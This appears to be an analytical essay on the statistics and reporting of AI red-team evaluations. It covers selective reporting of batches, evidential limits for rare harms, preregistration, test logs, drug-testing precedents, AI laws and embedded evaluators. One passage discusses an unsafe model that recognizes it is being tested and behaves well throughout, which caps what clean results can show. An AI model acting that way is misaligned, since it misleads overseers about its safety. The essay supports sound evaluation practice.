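A Bayesian who takes the published batch at face value will be 92% confident when 61% is justified. Taking the p-value of 0.0485 at face value is the same mistake, and no choice of prior for the failure rate corrects it. A reader who doesn't know how many batches were run also needs a prior for that number. If one batch and 20 batches seem equally likely, and the developer would have said so if no batch had been clean, the likelihood ratio is 2.3 to 1.

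More disclosure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer runs batches until one is clean and reveals how many it took. Each batch with a failure multiplies the likelihood ratio for 1% over 5% by 0.47, because such batches are less likely at a 1% failure rate than at 5%. If the fourth batch is the first clean one, the evidence barely favors 1%. If the first clean batch is the fifth or later, the evidence favors 5%. If the developer publishes all 20 batches and they contain 57 failures, the results favor 5% by more than 10^19 to 1.

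The likelihood approach can also be more lenient than a p-value. If a developer's first batch is clean and the reader knows that the developer ran no others, the ratio is 11.4 to 1 even if the developer would have hidden a bad batch. Berger and Wolpert illustrate this with John Pratt's story about a meter that couldn't read above 100. None of the readings had reached 100, but when a statistician learned that the backup meter was broken, he still wanted to redo the analysis. A likelihood theorist would consider the limit irrelevant because it hadn't concealed anything.

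Senn (2008), in *A note concerning a selection "paradox" of Dawid's*, quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's observation that a Bayesian conclusion about any quantity is the same whether one chose that quantity before or after seeing the data. This holds if the analysis uses all the data, so it does not justify reporting only favorable results. Senn adds that the conclusion can depend disturbingly on the prior.

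Suppose a model has no failures in 59 cybersecurity attempts and three failures in 59 attempts in each of five other harm categories. For a reader who thinks the categories are unrelated, the cybersecurity result favors a 1% failure rate over a 5% rate by 11.4 to 1. A reader who assumes all six categories share one failure rate would combine the results, which favor 5% over 1% by about 26,000 to 1. Most readers' views will lie somewhere between these two, but readers can't apply their views if the developer publishes only the cybersecurity result.

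### How much a clean result can show

Complete reporting lets readers calculate the right likelihood ratio, but that ratio may still be close to 1. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a risk is acceptable rather than unacceptable, given a testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest evidence of safety is a run with no harmful outputs. Rescoring or combining the results afterwards can't raise the ceiling.

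Let p be the unacceptable rate of harmful outputs and rp the acceptable one, with r between 0 and 1. A run of n independent prompts without harm favors the acceptable rate by

[(1 − rp)/(1 − p)]^n.

To favor it by a factor of F, the developer therefore needs

n ≥ ln F / ln[(1 − rp)/(1 − p)] ≈ ln F / [p(1 − r)].

The required number of prompts is proportional to 1/p, where p is the rate of the harm, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. The table shows, as odds, Kaur's results for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test set. It uses Kaur's main case, in which the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

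| Unacceptable rate | No harm in 520 prompts | One harm in 520 prompts | Harmless prompts needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable | 458 |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable | 918 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for unacceptable | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.9 to 1 for unacceptable | 46,049 |
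| 0.001% | 1.003 to 1 for acceptable | 2.0 to 1 for unacceptable | 460,514 |

Kaur uses these results to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. A clean result on an ordinary test set can provide substantial evidence about harms that occur about 1% of the time, but it provides almost no evidence about harms a hundred times rarer.

With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful output provide equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is 0.133%. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate, and the harmful output is stronger below it. Above about 0.267%, however, one harmful output is so much less than the unacceptable rate predicts that it counts in the model's favor. Kaur's remark that a clean result outweighs a single harm at a 1% rate therefore compares two results that are both evidence of safety. The unacceptable rate must be between 0.133% and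 about 0.267% for a single harmful output to count against the model and still be outweighed by a clean result.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start at even odds, the results must favor safety by 100 to 1. This takes 915 prompts without a harmful response for an unacceptable rate of 1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't double the odds once the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, since nobody has good estimates of those rates.

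### Attacks that separate safe from unsafe models

A test provides more evidence the more differently safe and unsafe models respond to it, so better attacks can provide far more evidence than extra prompts. If an expert's campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign favors safety by 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. A passive test for a harm with an unacceptable rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts, all with harmless responses, to match that.

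A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failure gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to 1 in favor of safety, and five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the better campaign. If it breaks 90% of both kinds, a failure provides no evidence at all.

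The p-value does not reflect this difference. Two failed campaigns give a p-value of 0.01 for the hypothesis that the model is unsafe in all three cases, because the calculation uses only the 90% success rate. The likelihood ratio is 81 to 1 in the first case, 2.25 to 1 in the second and 1 to 1 in the third. This is an advantage of the Bayesian approach, but it requires testers to know how often their attacks break models that are acceptably safe, which Kaur considers even harder to estimate than their success against unsafe ones.

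### If the assumptions change

Kaur's figures compare two fixed rates, and some depend heavily on which rates are chosen. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, a single harmful output can favor the unacceptable rate by at most 2 to 1. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unacceptable one, the maximum is 10 to 1, and the crossing point for 520 prompts moves from 0.133% to about 0.25%.

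Clean results are weak evidence about rare harms whichever rates are compared. The most favorable comparison is with a model that never fails, and even then 520 prompts without a failure favor that model over one with a 0.1% failure rate by only 1.7 to 1, and over one with a 0.01% rate by 1.05 to 1. Setting the acceptable rate to zero halves the number of prompts needed to reach 10 to 1, but for a 0.01% rate it still takes 23,025.

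A clean result is usually weaker evidence when the trials are not independent. In the earlier example of ten attempts on each of six scenarios, 60 clean attempts would favor a 1% failure rate over 5% by about 12 to 1 if the attempts were independent. With a within-scenario correlation of 0.5 at both failure rates, the ratio drops to 2 to 1.

A model that recognizes tests creates more severe dependence between answers, because one judgment about its situation may affect all of them. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognizing the test and behaving well throughout, a clean result can favor safety by at most 10 to 1, however many prompts are used. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attacks could detect rare harms with far fewer trials than the formula requires, and says that finding they could would move the boundary.

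A stricter judge can help by counting borderline answers. These are more common than severe ones, so it takes fewer prompts to rule them out. But a low rate of borderline answers is evidence about catastrophic ones only if the two are related, and the test doesn't show that they are.

A developer could avoid selection and optional stopping by choosing 59 attacks in advance, running them once and publishing every answer. If it found no failures, the likelihood ratio favoring a model that never fails over one that fails once in 10,000 attempts would still be only 1.006 to 1.

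## What should an evaluation report contain?

Readers can't tell from a published p-value how many batches the developer ran, when it decided to stop or why it chose that result. They can learn this if the developer keeps a plan written before the decisive test and a log of everything it ran. At a December 2024 workshop organized by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, participants from government, industry and academia acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no agreed best practices. Drug makers and medical researchers have faced similar problems for decades, and many of their rules would work for red-teaming too.

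### What to settle before the test

A report should label each result as exploratory or confirmatory, and give an ordinary p-value only for a confirmatory test. In an exploratory test, the red team looks for weaknesses, compares safeguards or tries out judges, and may change anything along the way. A confirmatory test checks one claim, with every choice fixed beforehand.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* includes a template for planning experiments on language models. It requires the rules for choosing a model to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. A red-team plan can meet the same standard if an outsider with the plan and the raw outputs would reach the same verdict as the developer. It should fix:

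- the null hypothesis, including the limit on the failure rate, the population of attacks and whether the rate is per attempt or per scenario
- the exact snapshot of the model, its settings and every safeguard that will be on
- the attack budget: how many scenarios, how many attempts on each, and what time, tools and information the attackers get
- the judge, its instructions and how people will check its decisions
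- what to do with errors and unreadable outputs
- when testing stops, and what happens if the model fails
- the analysis, including any correction for other tests

The plan should fix the maximum length of the target model's answers, because Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which measured attack success rates fell as answers got longer. CSET suggests also testing a version of the model without its safeguards. If the attacks fail against that version too, their failure against the safeguarded model is little evidence that the safeguards work.

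The template's creators set a rule for unreadable outputs. They reran each one once, dropped it if the rerun also failed, and gave up on a model if more than half of its outputs were unusable. A red team needs such a rule because it may otherwise look for technical faults only in the attempts that succeeded, which biases the p-value downward, just as rereading only the successes does.

A plan protects against selective reporting only if it is filed before the results exist. Researchers in a clinical trial can't see the outcomes before they treat the patients, but an AI developer can run the attacks in private, see a batch with favorable results and then file a plan for that batch. An outside tester can prevent this by withholding the confirmatory attacks from the developer until the plan is filed.

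### What to log and publish

The test log should have a line for every batch, including abandoned ones. Each line should give the date, the snapshot, the safeguards, the judge, the numbers of scenarios, attempts and successes, any exclusions, and whether the batch was exploratory or confirmatory. The log should cover every snapshot because outsiders have often seen only the last one. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluations until recently often took place on the final version, shortly before its public release.

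The developer should also store the result of every attempt, even if it publishes only totals. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. These mistakes often can't be corrected later without very detailed logs. The researchers had to run new experiments for their own paper because the stored data from earlier work weren't enough.

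For each test, the report should give successes out of attempts and successful scenarios out of all scenarios, with an interval for each rate. If no attack succeeded, the report should still give the interval's upper end. If testers made several attempts per scenario, the interval has to account for that, and listing the successes in each scenario lets readers check it. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

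The report should state which tests the developer treated as one family, how many there were, and which correction for multiple comparisons the developer used, if any. When a developer replaces a test, it should explain why and publish results on both the old and the new test for one release. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a change in results came from the model or the test.

### One test, two reports

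Take the developer with 20 batches of 59 attempts, one of them clean. A selective report might read:

> The model withstood all 59 attacks in our red-team test. This is statistically significant evidence (p = 0.0485) that its failure rate is below 5%.

Suppose the developer then runs one confirmatory batch. A full entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 5% of attacks from collection B succeed, with one attempt per scenario. |
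| Model | Release snapshot with input and output filters on, the same in all batches. |
| Exploratory tests | 20 batches, 1,180 attempts, each on a different scenario. 57 attacks succeeded (4.8%, 95% interval 3.7% to 6.2%). One batch had no successes. |
| Confirmatory test | 59 attempts on 59 new scenarios, which an outside tester drew after we filed the plan. Three attacks succeeded (5.1%, 95% interval 1.1% to 14.1%), p = 0.66. |
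| Judge | Automated. Two people reread all 59 confirmatory outputs, the 57 exploratory successes and 200 of the other exploratory outputs, chosen at random. They found no errors. |
| Exclusions | Four exploratory attempts returned no answer because of a server fault. We repeated each one once. |
| Correction | None. We planned and ran one confirmatory test. |
| Conclusion | The results do not support the claim. |

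With the full entry, readers would reach the opposite conclusion, even though it describes no attacks. They can also see how far to trust the judge. Finding no missed successes in 200 outputs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5% among the outputs the judge passed. The true exploratory failure rate could therefore be more than a percentage point higher than reported.

The exploratory totals would matter even if the confirmatory batch had been clean. The developer could then report a valid p-value of 0.0485, but because all the batches tested the same model on the same kind of attack, a reader could combine them and get 57 successes in 1,239 attempts, with a p-value of about 0.29. A reader who knew only about the confirmatory batch would be much too optimistic.

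### Testing pills until they pass

Barr Laboratories, an American drug manufacturer, used to disregard failing test results if later tests of the same sample came out well. The US government sued the company on behalf of the Food and Drug Administration. In 1993, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected part of each side's case. The government argued that a single failing result should condemn a batch unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Judge Alfred Wolin considered this extreme, since one bad result in a million would be enough. But he also held that a company can't keep retesting indefinitely. Its written procedure must set a point at which testing ends, and if the results are still unsatisfactory then, the company must reject the batch.

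Judge Wolin's rules for leaving out results would suit a red team's log. When Barr used past production to show that a manufacturing process was reliable, it could exclude a test result only if an investigation had traced it to an error by the analyst or operator. A failure had to stay in if later passes merely cast doubt on it. Barr also had to account for every gap in the series of batches. Wolin accepted that it had left out batches made by a different process, but not that it had failed to note the gaps. A red team may have an equally good reason to leave out batches of tests run on an older model snapshot, but it should list them.

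The court gave less guidance on how many retests to allow. If Barr's investigation of a failing chemical test found no cause, two more analysts retested the sample. Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the limits. Wolin rejected this fixed rule because the right number of retests depended on the history of the product and the batch. A statistician would worry about that flexibility, since a company could use it to keep testing.

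A fixed retest rule in red-teaming can add little to the chance that an unsafe model passes. Suppose a model that fails its first batch of 59 tests gets two more batches, and passes only if neither contains a failure. A model with a 5% failure rate then passes 5.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a single batch. If the model needs only one of the three batches to be free of failures, it passes 13.9% of the time.

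FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) is firmer than the court about the number of retests. The agency calls it "testing into compliance" when a company repeats a test until it passes and then disregards the failures without scientific justification. The guidance, which explains binding regulations but isn't itself legally binding, recommends that companies set the maximum number of retests in advance, never change it in response to the results, and report all results, both passing and suspect.

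The FDA also warns that averages can hide problems. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labeled dose. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, and so do 80%, 85% and 105%. The first set suggests a batch that is slightly too weak, and the second suggests an unreliable test or an uneven batch. An attack success rate of 5% is just as ambiguous without the results for each scenario.

If an attack succeeds and a careful reader confirms it, the model really did fail, even if the next seven attempts don't succeed. Those attempts only lower the estimated failure rate. One FDA rule therefore doesn't transfer to red-teaming. In one of the agency's examples, a company gets a first result of 89.5%, then seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. After a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch, the company may conclude that the first result was a fluke and release the batch. This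 is reasonable because all eight tests measure the same material.

Barr later accepted stricter disclosure under a consent order. According to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported*, the company had to inform the FDA of every failing result for products it brought back to market, for two years after the agency approved their validation. An article in BioPharm International argues that testing into compliance is the worst statistical abuse in the industry, but that the court's "peculiar judicial conclusions" and the FDA's response turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

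### Drug trials that disappeared

Selective reporting is hard to measure because outsiders rarely have a complete list of tests. Antidepressants are an exception because companies seeking drug approval had to register their trials with the FDA and submit the results, including those they never published. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the agency's records with the medical literature for 74 trials of 12 drugs.

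The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Publication also made the drugs' average effect look about a third larger.

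The drugs still did better than placebo when the researchers combined all the FDA's data, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real effect. The study couldn't determine whether companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them. Readers were misled either way, and the researchers could measure by how much only because they had a complete list of trials.

A public plan should make it harder to switch to a more flattering result. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, only two of 25 did. All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance on a public website, and none of the earlier ones had. In 12 of the 25 later trials,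 researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which they might have reported as the main result if they hadn't registered a different one.

This suggests that registration made a difference, but other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have tested the most promising ideas. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in how often trials used a placebo and no link between industry co-sponsorship and positive results, so those two factors are unlikely explanations. But every early trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time. The drop from 57% to 8% is therefore not a reliable forecast of how much the share of favorable red-team results would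 fall once developers file plans.

### What the law asks for

AI developers have no equivalent of the FDA's list of trials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. The law doesn't require them to publish the number of tests, error bars or results they left out of the assessment, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reporting a p-value from the best of 20 batches might violate that ban. However, the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and most red-teaming concerns lesser harms.

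SB 53's rules on redaction would work well for test logs. Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

New York came closer to requiring a test log. The version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record the tests used in any assessment in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Developers might still have been able to leave out a discarded batch by arguing that they hadn't used it in their assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) lists the act's main duties from January 2027 as publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours.

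According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits could do far more to deter selective reporting if auditors ask for the complete list of test batches than if they check only that a framework exists.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. For the most capable models, the code requires rigorous, reproducible evaluations and a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. Developers must also send regulators at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling stops developers from picking flattering examples within a test, but they can still pick a flattering test. The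 code does not require them to report the number of test batches, and the public gets at most a summary of the report.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses uncertainty most directly. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for performance assessments "with associated measures of uncertainty" and formal documentation of results. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also recommended statistical analysis of uncertainty in its January 2026 draft practices for automated benchmark tests. A report that gives an error bar for the best of 20 batches would follow that advice but still mislead readers.

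### Letting an outsider read the log

A developer that can't publish its full log can show it to an independent reviewer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company presents this as a substitute for publishing all its safety information, and adds that evaluators need to be independent, for example by owning no equity in the company they assess.

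The team has six people. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

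OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's project comes close to checking a test log. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with access to the run's snapshots and monitoring records.

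Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), show how redaction can work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

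Such a right is valuable because readers can't tell from a redacted report whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An assessor could make a similar statement about red-teaming: "The developer ran 21 batches on this snapshot, and the published report accounts for all of them."

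NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot program as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced. Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes the program and the choice of assessors. The restrictions matter because an assessor who sees only selected models and records can't vouch that the log of tests is complete. An assessor with broad access would still have to set out to count the tests.

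### Secrecy, cost and gaming

CSET considers security and the protection of proprietary data understandable reasons for companies to withhold details of their testing. Neither is a good reason to hide totals, except perhaps in a sensitive area such as biological weapons, where attackers might use even a success rate to decide whether to keep trying. In such an area, the developer could publish the number of batches and show the results only to an auditor.

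A developer can also let auditors check its log for later edits without making the log public. After each batch, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the log. Changing even one entry would change the hash, so an auditor who later receives the log can recompute the hash and compare the two to confirm that nobody has edited the log. To find batches that were never logged, the auditor would have to compare the log with independent records, such as the computing time used or the requests sent to the model, because the hash covers only what is in the log.

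Software that runs attacks can log them as it goes with little extra work. Human testers need more time to keep a log, and investigating every oddity would take a lot of work. The court in the Barr case accepted that a full investigation isn't always necessary, as long as the company looks into each failing result and writes down what it found. A red team could likewise give each exploratory batch a single line in the log and save the detailed checks for the confirmatory test.

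A more serious worry is that publishing exploratory results would discourage exploration. A team that makes 100,000 difficult attempts will find more failures than one that makes 100 easy ones, and may get worse press for it. If developers respond by testing less, the public is worse off. Labeling the results as exploratory and grouping them into totals should help, though some readers will ignore the labels. The FDA offers a useful model by letting a company test a rejected batch as often as it likes to find out what went wrong. Unlimited testing is harmful only when the company can use one of the extra results to pass the product.

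Developers can also game the plans. If a published plan includes the attacks, anyone, including the developer, can train a model to resist them, so the public version should describe how the tester will draw the attacks without listing them. If plans are sealed, a developer could file 20, run a batch under each and open only one that produced a clean batch. A model at the 5% limit would then have the same 63% chance of a clean batch as before. A public registry prevents this if it shows how many plans each developer has filed, even while their contents stay secret.

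Even a developer who registers only one plan can choose it to favor a false result. The paper that proposed the next-model protocol tested two ways of doing this: registering the setup with the largest false effect on the newest model, and registering the one that had misled the most models so far. The false effect still disappeared on the next model at least 60% of the time, but in the remaining cases the registered plan made it look credible. In red-teaming, a developer could choose an easy population of attacks or a generous limit and then follow the plan exactly. The p-value would be valid for the claim in the plan, but readers would have to judge whether that claim was worth testing.
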